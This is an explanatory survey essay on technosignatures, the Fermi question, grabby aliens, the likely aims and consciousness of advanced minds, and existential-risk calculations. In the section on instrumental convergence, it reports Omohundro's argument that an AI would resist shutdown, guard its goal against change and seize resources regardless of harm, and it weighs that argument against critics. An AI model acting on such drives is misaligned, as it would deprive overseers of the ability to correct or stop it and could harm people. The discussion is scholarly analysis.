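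In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Balbi and Ćirković (2021) studied how long technosignatures (detectable signs of technology) last, rather than how long their makers last. Astronomers can see a technosignature R light years away only if it existed R years ago. Balbi and Ćirković simulated a million technosignatures within 1,000 light years, starting at random times in the galaxy's history, and kept those that met this condition. Nearly all of those lasted a million years or more, and their median age was over 100 million years.

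In the same simulations, if each sign lasts 1,000 years, about ten million must have appeared within 1,000 light years of Earth, or roughly one for every star there, for astronomers to have one in view. If each lasts a billion years, ten are enough.

The million-year result comes mostly from the lifetimes that Balbi and Ćirković assumed. They treated every order of magnitude up to a billion years as equally likely, so a lifetime of 100 million to a billion years was as probable as one of 100 to 1,000 years. When each technosignature counts in proportion to its lifetime, those lasting more than a million years make up 99.9 per cent of the total.

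Balbi later tried other assumptions with a different co-author. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, reason that signals which need energy and maintenance should be rarer the longer they last. They let the probability of a lifetime L fall in proportion to L^(−α). An α of 1 gives the earlier assumption, and long lifetimes still dominate up to about 2. At an α of 3, however, 95 per cent of the signals that astronomers detect would last less than 20 years. (This assumes that the shortest signals last one year. If the shortest lasted a century, the figure would be 2,000 years.)

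An α above 2 follows from one version of Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a technology's expected remaining life is proportional to its age. If that version holds, short-lived signals must be extremely common for astronomers to detect any. Balbi and Grimaldi estimate that about ten billion such signals must have started over the galaxy's history, or about one a year.

The approach therefore depends on how quickly long lifetimes become rare, and there are no data on this from beyond the Earth. Finding several young technosignatures would be strong evidence against the idea that old ones dominate. These calculations describe what a technosignature would probably be like if one were found, but they give no reason to think that any exist.

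### The Fermi question

In 1950, over lunch at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The question is serious because crossing the galaxy takes little time compared with the galaxy's age. Ivliev (2026) calculates this for small AI-run probes in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a probe could cross the galaxy in ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Getting a ten-kilogram probe to that speed takes about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, as much as the sunlight falling on a square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours.

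Armstrong and Sandberg extended the question to other galaxies in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). In their plan, machines take Mercury apart to build solar collectors. Each batch powers the construction of the next, so the work takes only about three decades. The finished swarm launches self-copying probes at every galaxy they can reach before the expansion of the universe carries it away. Probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach over four billion galaxies, compared with about 100 million at 50 per cent.

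The launches would use about six hours of the Sun's output, which gives the paper its title. Dividing that energy among four billion galaxies gives 2 × 10²¹ joules for each, enough for a perfectly efficient launcher to accelerate nearly four tonnes to 99 per cent of the speed of light.

This is another existence proof, and it depends heavily on automation. Factories must copy themselves with little help, and probes must still work after millions or billions of years and be able to slow down when they arrive. If all this is possible, civilisations in millions of other galaxies have had time to reach us. We then have to explain why no visitors have come from those galaxies, as well as why none have come from our own.

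Ivliev surveys the usual explanations for why we see no other civilisations. Some step between lifeless matter and an expanding civilisation may almost never happen, an idea known as the Great Filter. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that, given how uncertain our knowledge of biology is, we could easily be alone in the observable universe. Colonies might also spread in patches and leave gaps, fast-growing civilisations might collapse, or old ones might be aestivating (lying dormant until the universe cools).

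Ivliev argues that a civilisation with AI-run industry in space would expand at least a little, because doing so would be useful and take few resources, but that it would do so quietly, with small probes. Since no such probes seem to be here, Ivliev infers that no old civilisation of this kind arose within reach of us. The evidence for this is thin, because astronomers couldn't yet spot a ten-kilogram probe in the asteroid belt.

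### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, reason from the absence of visible alien civilisations and the date at which humanity appeared. They assume that intelligent life requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation.

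About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them around 2,000 times as long. If their planets stay habitable, most civilisations should appear in the distant future. Humanity would then seem surprisingly early, having appeared only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

Hanson and colleagues propose an explanation for why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history. They suppose that some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. Civilisations like ours can't arise in space that grabby ones have already taken, so if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, a civilisation like ours can only appear early.

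The model has three parameters, and the evidence for each is different.

The Earth's history gives an estimate of the **number of hard steps**. If a planet completes all its hard steps in time, n steps divide its habitable period into n + 1 roughly equal waits. The Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared within about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 5.4/0.4 − 1 = 12.5 steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 5.4/1.1 − 1 = 3.9 steps. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.

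Hanson and colleagues estimate the birth rate of grabby civilisations from today's date in the history of the universe. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within ten million years, so they treat our date as a random pick from the dates when grabby civilisations begin. This fixes the birth rate to within about a factor of two.

The faster a civilisation expands, the less time observers have between first seeing it and being reached by it. Suppose one starts a billion light years away and, for simplicity, space itself isn't expanding. At 10 per cent of the speed of light, observers here could watch it approach for nine billion years. At 50 per cent they would have one billion years, and at 90 per cent only about 110 million. Grabby civilisations should already hold much of the universe, and most that we could see would look far larger than the full Moon. Since we see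 none, Hanson and colleagues infer that these civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

With these values, grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and roughly one arises for every million galaxies. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they will meet another grabby civilisation in 200 million to two billion years.

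### How far to trust the model

The model's good fit is not in itself evidence for it, because its three parameters are adjusted to match three sets of observations. If humanity had appeared a few billion years later, a different birth rate would have fitted just as well. The case for grabby aliens therefore depends on whether humanity is surprisingly early.

How early humanity is among civilisations depends mainly on whether the planets of small, long-lived stars are habitable. Many of these planets may keep one side permanently facing their star, and the stars' flares may make life difficult. If no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, humanity would be in the first 11 per cent of civilisations even with six hard steps, which would be only mildly surprising. Hanson and colleagues reply that advanced life might arise in many ways, including on ocean worlds, where most of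 these problems matter less.

Fewer hard steps would also weaken the puzzle. The estimates of 3.9 and 12.5 come from just two intervals in one planet's history. If evolution sometimes had to wait for slow changes in the environment, there could be fewer hard steps.

Another weakness of the speed estimate is that it assumes we would recognise a grabby civilisation from far away. Ivliev's quiet probes would leave no such obvious signs. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes are subtle, we can't infer from the empty sky how fast anyone is expanding. They suggest that astronomers look for long circular arcs, which would mark the borders of occupied space.

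Proof that small stars can't support advanced life would remove most of the reason for the model, and observing a slowly expanding civilisation would contradict its speed estimate. Finding a quiet civilisation nearby would be harder to interpret. If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, we should expect at least one other quiet civilisation to have existed in our galaxy only if there are over 10,000 quiet ones for each grabby one. We should expect one to be active there now only if the ratio is over ten million, assuming that quiet civilisations last a million years on average.

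Such a discovery would suggest that civilisations almost never become grabby, because they die out, choose not to expand or are unable to. Hanson and colleagues conclude that it is hard to be optimistic about finding aliens soon and, at the same time, about humanity's chances of spreading through the universe.

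## Inferring what such minds would want and experience

Physics can show that a civilisation could surround its star with computers, but not that it would want to. Writers who try to predict how advanced minds would behave mostly start from aims that would help with almost any goal, behaviour that would survive competition, or ideas that any thinking creature would come across. Critics reply that minds could differ from ours far more than we imagine. It is even harder to work out what such minds would experience, if anything.

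### Aims that serve almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless their makers explicitly counteracted them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't play while off. It would protect its goal from changes, since a future version with a different goal might give up chess. It would also try to get more space, time, free energy and matter, no matter who was harmed.

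Omohundro expected such a machine to pursue its goal consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without being better off. Rivals can exploit inconsistencies like this, so a machine that can improve itself would have a reason to remove them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made two general claims about intelligence and goals. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, even counting grains of sand. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would still pursue similar intermediate ones, such as survival, better technology and more resources.

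This reasoning predicts that a civilisation without rivals would expand. Expansion would take few resources, because a single self-copying probe could start the settlement of much of the universe. Bostrom argued that even a mind that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to plan better and build stronger defences. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made them correctly.

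The paperclip example works only if the machine loses nothing it cares about by expanding, a condition Bostrom states. Suppose each check misses one error in a million. The second check improves the chance of success by at most one in a million, and the third by at most one in a trillion. If the machine also cared about leaving the stars alone, even a billionth as much as about its paperclips, it would stop after the second check. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

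Sandberg and colleagues applied convergence to aliens in their paper on aestivation. They accept that guessing at an advanced civilisation's values may be futile, but argue that creating happiness, gaining knowledge and performing valued actions all take resources. One exception they describe is a civilisation that values knowledge only when all its members share it, which would gain much less from colonies too far away to stay in contact.

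Resources can be useful without being worth pursuing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Wanting some power is also very different from wanting permanent control over everyone else, and he argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish that agents would want such control.

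Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. He found that Sia would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later. He found no general tendency to seek survival or resources. For example, if Sia wanted only to deliver some milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

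Suppose one path lets an agent choose among three outcomes and another leads only to a fourth. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the first path is the right one three times out of four, because it offers more choices. But if each path offers two outcomes, the odds are even, and nobody can predict which path the agent will take without knowing its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proved that this difficulty is general: no measure of power that most agents would have reason to pursue can rank every set of options. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. For example, an agent that could bring about any of 999 out of 1,000 possible outcomes could almost always reach its favourite.

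Convergence is therefore most informative about a unified civilisation that has no equals and cares little about what its expansion destroys. Bostrom accepts that rivals would complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. A latecomer might find that others had already taken everything within reach.

Even a unified civilisation might not keep the same goals for millions of years. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can pursue its goals rationally without having to preserve them. Omohundro himself describes how a machine could benefit from changing its goals. It could give itself a real desire to take revenge, even when doing so would leave it worse off, and reveal that desire to others as a deterrent.

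### What competition would select

In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), the historian Steven Dick based his prediction on cultural evolution. He estimated that the first intelligent species could have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago. Culture changes much faster than biology, so such a species would have had plenty of time to build minds better than its own. His "intelligence principle" is that improving and preserving knowledge and intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution, and that any society able to increase its intelligence will do so or put itself at risk.

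Dick concluded that a technological civilisation more than about 1,000 years old would almost certainly be postbiological. If civilisations last a billion years and are biological for only the first thousand, one in a million of those existing now would be biological.

That estimate can hold even if most civilisations die early. If only one civilisation in a thousand outlived its biological stage, but each survivor lasted a billion years, 99.9 per cent of existing civilisations would still be postbiological. Exceptions to the intelligence principle would change the estimate much more. If one in ten of the long-lived civilisations refused to replace itself with machines, about one in ten existing civilisations would be biological.

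Dick's evidence for the principle comes from humans. Knowledge gives people and societies an advantage, and he thinks greater intelligence helped our species outcompete its relatives. He acknowledges that scientists have no accepted theory of how cultures evolve, even on Earth, and that nobody knows what would motivate an advanced civilisation. His more detailed predictions rely more on analogy. He suggests, for example, that old machine civilisations might study young biological ones much as anthropologists study human origins.

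The anthropologist Kathryn Denning has criticised how writers on alien life generalise from human history. They often assume that all societies develop through the same stages from simple to complex, an idea that most anthropologists gave up long ago. Human societies also all belong to one species on one planet, and many have influenced one another, so they can't serve as a sample of independent civilisations. Denning's criticism weakens the claim that human history reveals a direction all old civilisations would follow, though it doesn't show that they remain biological.

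In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to avoid the question of motive. He imagined colonists spreading from star to star, with each colony launching the next generation of ships. He argued that if nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, the colonists at the leading edge will eventually be those whose strategies keep them moving fastest, whatever their reasons for travelling.

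Suppose the stars are ten light years apart and every ship travels at a tenth of the speed of light, so each trip takes 100 years. Colonists who spend 1,000 years at each star before moving on need 1,100 years per step, while those who spend 500 need 600. The second group reaches its 1,000th new star half a million years earlier. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* similarly argues that others would outnumber colonists who travelled too slowly, stayed too long or chose not to reproduce.

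This prediction covers only the frontier. In a mailing-list exchange, Leitl asked where the colonists' artefacts were, and Wei Dai objected that competition might act only at the borders and leave the regions behind them relatively untouched. Hanson doubted those regions would stay untouched for long. He suggested that a wave of colonists might already have passed through our region without settling.

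Selection also needs many generations. *Space races* points out that colonists who send probes directly over very long distances go through only a few generations, so internal competition might produce different strategies. A civilisation could also agree to restrain its colonists before they leave. Hanson (2008) accepts that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

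### Ideas that any mind might find

Competition might favour certain behaviour in very different creatures, and shared problems might lead them to similar ideas. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that we could talk to aliens who were willing to cooperate. All problem-solvers have limited time, space and materials, so he expected them to have symbols for objects, causes and goals. If a scene has 50 features, they can be combined in about a quadrillion ways. A creature that didn't group features into objects would never see the same thing twice, so it couldn't learn from experience.

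Minsky also argued that very simple ideas are few and far apart. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the simplest Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a short set of rules, and examined the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their data and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one, which is a basic form of counting. A machine that counted in a truly different way would need much more complicated rules, so a search through simple processes would find ordinary counting first.

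Arithmetic does not allow small changes either. If someone removed the number 4 and made 2 + 2 equal 5, then 5 would have to be even, and so would 7 and 9. Making everything work again would only rename the ordinary numbers. If 139 and 145 were the same number, 6 would equal 0 and 4 + 5 would equal 3, and this arithmetic would be useless for keeping track of real things.

The experiment somewhat supports the idea that aliens would count as we do. But which rules look simple depends partly on the notation, and evolution doesn't try Turing machines in order. Minsky called his own arguments "very weak" and accepted that complicated ideas could have many alternatives. He also thought the arguments might apply only while a species was concerned with survival and control of the physical world.

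Even if Minsky is right that aliens would share some of our ideas, they could have different aims. A creature that protects its children and one that counts grains of sand for its own sake could use the same arithmetic. His argument supports some hope of communicating with aliens, perhaps even about trade, but we can't infer from it what they would want to trade for.

### How different minds could be

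The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined a mind to which Minsky's hopes wouldn't apply. In *Solaris* (1961), scientists spend generations studying a living ocean that covers a planet and controls its orbit around two suns. They can see that it solves hard problems, but never manage to communicate with it or work out what it wants. The novel shows how an observer could recognise a mind's abilities without understanding its motives, though it isn't evidence that such a mind could exist.

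In his 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman rejected a single dividing line between things with and without minds, and proposed mapping the many ways in which abilities and mechanisms can differ. In 2008 Yudkowsky compared the range of possible minds to a huge map with all biological life inside one tiny circle and all humans inside a smaller one.

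Bostrom gives the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem very different to us but whose brains had nearly the same structure. He also repeats Yudkowsky's joke about old magazine covers on which bug-eyed aliens carry off women in torn dresses. The artists seem to have assumed that a giant insect would find humans attractive.

Real minds need not be spread evenly across the range of possible minds, because evolution and engineers each produce only certain kinds. Bostrom thinks that evolved aliens might well care about food, injury and offspring, and that social ones might resent cheats or worry about their reputations. An emulation might inherit the motives of the person it copied. A newly designed machine need not care about any of these things, but if its designers were competent, one could predict something about it from their aims.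 Gallow similarly argues that training could make a machine more likely to want to do the task it was trained for.

Vinge argued most strongly that such minds would be unpredictable in his 1993 essay on the technological singularity, his name for the point at which minds greater than ours take control of events. Curtis and colleagues report that he thought natural laws or evolutionary pressures might constrain these minds, but that we couldn't predict their choices from our intuitions about behaviour, ethics and society.

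Some predictions are still possible. A beginner who plays a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can confidently predict who will win. Bostrom likewise thinks we might predict some of a superintelligence's intermediate goals, but not the methods it would use to reach them. The chess prediction is easy because we know the champion wants to win, but with an alien mind, we are often trying to find out what it wants.

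Knowing a mind's motive may not be enough to predict what astronomers would see. Curtis and colleagues imagine two minds at the centres of galaxies, each trying to keep rivals away from its black hole. One hides, perhaps by beaming its waste heat in directions where few observers would notice. The other advertises its presence to intimidate competitors and suppresses civilisations that might challenge it.

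### Explaining silence without exceptions

Writers often use guesses about motive to explain why astronomers see no aliens. Advanced civilisations might prefer virtual worlds, for example, or be afraid to reveal themselves. Such an explanation has to apply to every civilisation that astronomers would otherwise have noticed. In 2014 Wright and his colleagues called overlooking this requirement the "monocultural fallacy".

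If each of N civilisations independently stays quiet with probability p, the chance that all of them do is pᴺ.

| Chance that each stays quiet | All of 10 stay quiet | All of 1,000 | All of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 37% | Almost zero |
| 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.9% | 37% |

A preference that 99 per cent of civilisations share could easily explain the silence of ten civilisations, but not of a thousand. Civilisations also contain groups that disagree, and distant colonies may change over time, so each civilisation could produce its own exceptions.

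The calculation doesn't apply if the same cause keeps all the civilisations quiet. If interstellar travel were physically impossible, for example, no civilisation could do it, whatever it wanted. One civilisation might also force the rest to keep quiet, which is how the sleepers in the aestivation hypothesis would deal with exceptions. Sandberg and colleagues considered the weaker claim that only some civilisations aestivate and that we happen to live among them. They accepted that treating our region as unusual would weaken their explanation.

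### Whether superintelligent aliens would be conscious

A machine could behave in all these ways without feeling anything. The philosopher Susan Schneider agrees with Dick that the most advanced aliens would probably be superintelligent machines, but she argues that they may not be conscious.

Schneider's main argument starts from the idea that conscious attention seems to matter most to humans when a task is new and difficult. A learner driver has to think about every gear change, while an experienced driver changes gear without noticing. A superintelligence might already be an expert at everything, so it might never need such slow, deliberate thought. She adds that nobody knows whether silicon chips can support consciousness, and that engineers might have reasons to leave it out even if it is possible.

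The comparison with human experts has limits. No mind is an expert on a problem that nobody has solved, and a superintelligence would presumably work on many such problems. A human expert's skill may also become unconscious because human attention is limited, and a different kind of mind might not have that restriction.

Theories of consciousness also disagree about such machines. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, so a machine with a similar arrangement could be conscious whatever its level of skill. According to integrated information theory, a conventional digital computer has too little integration among its physical parts to be more than minimally conscious, even while running a perfect emulation of a brain.

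Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue for machine consciousness, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour stays the same throughout, including what they say about their experiences. If consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish suddenly when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron or fade while the person sincerely described it as vivid. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the final mind would probably be conscious.

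That argument helps the case for emulations more than the case for machines with a completely different design. A reader could also avoid the difficulty by accepting that people might be wrong about their own fading experience.

Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Jeremy Pober give another argument that evolved aliens would be conscious. If many species had independently developed complex behaviour and societies, it would be a strange coincidence for only ours to be conscious. They don't extend this to robots designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness. The argument therefore supports consciousness in evolved aliens, which Dick expects to be rare, more than in their machines.

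Schneider recommends waiting for evidence before assuming that machines can or can't be conscious. Her argument about expertise gives a reason to doubt that advanced machines would be conscious, but it applies an observation about human brains to minds that may work quite differently.

### How much a fast mind lives

If a fast mind is conscious, it might experience far more in a year than a person does. Carl Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) lists speed as one reason digital minds might gain more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Other reasons include lower living costs and a possible capacity for much stronger pleasures. Speed matters morally only if wellbeing depends on subjective time rather than time on an outside clock.

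The case for subjective time is strongest for an emulation. Suppose an operator runs one day of an emulation's life at human speed, then restarts it from the same point and runs the same day 1,000 times faster. The emulation has the same thoughts and feelings in the same order and forms the same memories, but the second run takes about 86 seconds. If the day was equally good or bad both times, a mind running at the higher speed would live 1,000 days of that same value for every day that passes outside.

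Counting outside time instead has odd results. If the operator slowed the emulation to a thousandth of human speed, an hour of pain would last 42 days of outside time. The emulation would still remember an hour of pain, but the slow run would count as 1,000 times worse.

The choice also affects how to use energy. The table uses Hanson's assumption for ems, that the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed.

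| Speed-up | Cost per outside year | Subjective years per outside year | Subjective years per unit of cost | Outside years per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |

A fast mind experiences more subjective time in each outside year, but no more for the same energy. If outside time is what counts, the best use of energy is to run minds as slowly as possible. Slow minds could be the better choice even if subjective time is what counts, because in Sandberg's model of waste heat each step of computation uses less energy when the machine runs more slowly.

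The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023), argues that the case for measuring welfare by subjective time is weaker than it looks. He finds no account of felt duration that explains why a pain would be worse if it felt longer, although it seems natural to think so. On some plausible accounts, felt duration wouldn't matter in itself. Anyone who accepts this would still have to explain what differs, from an emulation's point of view, between a day run fast and one run slowly.

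Animals raise a similar problem. People usually stop seeing a light flicker when it flashes more than about 60 times a second, while some flies can still detect flicker at 250. A fly may therefore take in more detail each second, but this doesn't show that the second feels longer to it. Doubling a film's frame rate, for example, makes the film look smoother without making it seem longer.

Nobody can measure how much an alien or newly designed mind experiences by counting its processor steps, because two machines might produce the same thoughts with very different numbers of steps. Bennett's method for reversible computing runs a program forwards and then backwards to clear its memory, and nobody knows whether a mind run this way would have its experiences once, twice or not at all.

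An emulation that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human brain plausibly lives about 1,000 times as much as a human in each outside year, if it is conscious and subjective time is what matters. Some of that extra life might not be worth having, since the emulation might spend much of it waiting for the slower world outside.

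## From counts of possible future minds to present priorities

If a conscious emulation's life can be worth as much as a human one, estimates of how much computation a star could power can also be used to estimate how many good lives it could support. Bostrom (2003) reasoned this way in *Astronomical Waste*. Stars are already radiating energy into empty space, and he argued that each second this energy goes unused reduces the number of worthwhile lives the universe will ever contain.

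### Counting the lives in a supercluster

Bostrom began with the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed that it has about 10¹³ stars. He took 10⁴² operations a second as the computing power that a civilisation could get from each star, and 10¹⁷ as the number that a human brain performs. Simulating the minds' surroundings would add little, so

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

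human-like minds could run at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives. A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second. (Bostrom rounds this up to 10²⁹.)

The figure of 10⁴² comes from Bradbury's work on Matrioshka brains. His estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ times humanity's capacity for thought equals 6 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ human brains, and Bostrom's figures give 10²⁵ per star. Bostrom therefore used the design consistently, but the match isn't independent evidence, since both numbers come from Bradbury. Bostrom also describes the computer as planet-sized, which can only refer to the amount of material in it, since a Matrioshka brain is a swarm.

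The laws of physics seem to allow Bostrom's figure. At room temperature, the Sun's output is enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a second, or 100,000 for each operation in his estimate. This doesn't show that anyone could build the machines or that the programs would be conscious.

Bostrom considered his estimate cautious. An earlier estimate, based on how fast the supercluster's entropy is rising, had put the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives a century. He rejected that figure as a lower bound because it assumed a civilisation could use all the lost entropy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

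The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

| Assumption | Lives at any one time | Potential lives lost per second |
|---|---|---|
| A brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| A brain performs 10¹⁷ (Bostrom) | 10³⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| A brain performs 10²⁰ | 10³⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Biological people only, 10¹⁰ around each star | 10²³ | 3 × 10¹³ |

If simulating a human brain takes a thousand times more computation than estimated, delay loses a thousand times fewer potential lives. Leaving out machine minds reduces the loss far more, by a factor of 10¹⁵, but each second of delay still loses about 30 trillion potential lives, thousands of times the number of people now alive.

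These counts have ethical implications only when combined with a view about value. Bostrom's argument rests on the assumptions that the absence of a happy person who could have existed is a loss, that such losses can be added together, and that they matter equally whenever they occur. Utilitarians who want the greatest total wellbeing accept all of these assumptions. Bostrom points out that people who also value friendship, character or beauty can reach the same conclusion, provided that one person's good life doesn't count for less because many others also have good lives.

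### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should give priority to reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, even though a loss this large seems to call for the fastest possible technological progress. His reason was that an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of the future, rather than the part lost through delay.

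His comparison is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a settled supercluster would last for T years and produce the same value in each. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of the total. Raising the chance of ever settling it by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the total, so the two are equal when

d = 0.01 × T.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could use them for one billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, which is the figure Bostrom gives. The acceptable delay is longer if survival is in doubt, because delay loses nothing in the cases where humanity dies out anyway. With even odds of survival, it would be 20 million years.

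The number of lives cancels out of this comparison. The result is the same for 10³⁸ machine minds as for 10²³ biological people, so the most doubtful inputs don't affect the choice between speed and safety. The result depends heavily on T, the length of the future. If T were a million years, one percentage point would be worth a delay of only 10,000 years.

Discounting has a similar effect. If later benefits lose 1 per cent of their value each year, an endless future is worth only about 100 times its first year. Reducing risk by one percentage point is then worth about one year of delay. Bostrom says his conclusion can hold with some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny for millions of years of delay to be acceptable.

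### If only existing people count

Many people don't think that failing to create someone is a loss. Bostrom considered a version of utilitarianism concerned mainly with people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction in 2003 would have been bad because it would have cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. That would be a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty and disease, so reducing the risk of extinction would be one important aim among several.

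The answer changes if people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the distant future. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of the necessary medical breakthroughs below about 1 per cent. How soon they came would then matter too, because people who died of old age first would miss the benefits.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out this second view for AI. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching the superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

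(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

These thresholds compare launching at once with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it is much longer when the initial risk is very high and research progresses slowly. The paper leaves out future generations, which is the main reason its delays are so much shorter than the millions of years Bostrom found acceptable in 2003, when he counted them.

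### Thorstad's constant-risk model

The 2003 comparison assumes that once humanity has avoided catastrophe, it will last for billions of years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) asks what happens if the danger never goes away. His objection doesn't depend on rejecting utilitarian ethics, because he accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives are better and that people should maximise expected value (the sum of each outcome's value times its probability).

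Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. Every term in the sum contains that chance exactly once, so the whole sum grows by a fraction fr/(1 − r). The gain is

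v(1 − r)/r × fr/(1 − r) = fv.

If the risk r is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth 0.8/0.2, or four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, multiplies that value by 0.82/0.80, which brings it to 4.1 centuries, a gain of a tenth of a century. If r is only 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999 centuries, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth still adds only a tenth of a century. Survival brings a longer future when the risk is lower, but the cut adds less to the chance of survival, and the two effects cancel exactly.

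Removing all of this century's risk would therefore gain only v, the value of one extra century. Thorstad also considers a project that cuts the risk by one trillionth. If a century contains ten billion lives, the project saves a hundredth of a life on average, and lifting a few people out of poverty might do more good.

In this model, cutting Bostrom's one percentage point from an r of 20 per cent reduces the risk by one-twentieth, so it gains only a twentieth of a century, or five years of life at humanity's present scale. Constant risk works like a discount rate, because distant benefits are less likely to arrive. Thorstad notes that critics of longtermism (the view that the far-future effects of our actions matter most) could appeal to this discounting instead of claiming that later lives matter less.

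One might object that later centuries could be worth much more than ours. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent if the value of a century stays constant, or if it grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, or to the square or cube of that number. Cubic growth would fit a civilisation that settles space in all directions at a steady speed.

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% |
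|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth increases the gain in every column, but by much less when the risk is high. Thorstad reaches the surprising conclusion that pessimism about extinction usually weakens the case for making its prevention a priority. People who think the risk is high have more to prevent, but they should also expect a shorter future.

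Reducing the risk for all later centuries at once helps less than one might expect. If r is 20 per cent, cutting it by 10 per cent in every century gains five-ninths of a century's value. Cutting it by 90 per cent gains 45 centuries' value, but few actions today could have such a large effect for thousands of years.

### What the large estimates leave out

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines particular estimates, including one from 2013 in which Bostrom assumed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10⁸ lives on average.

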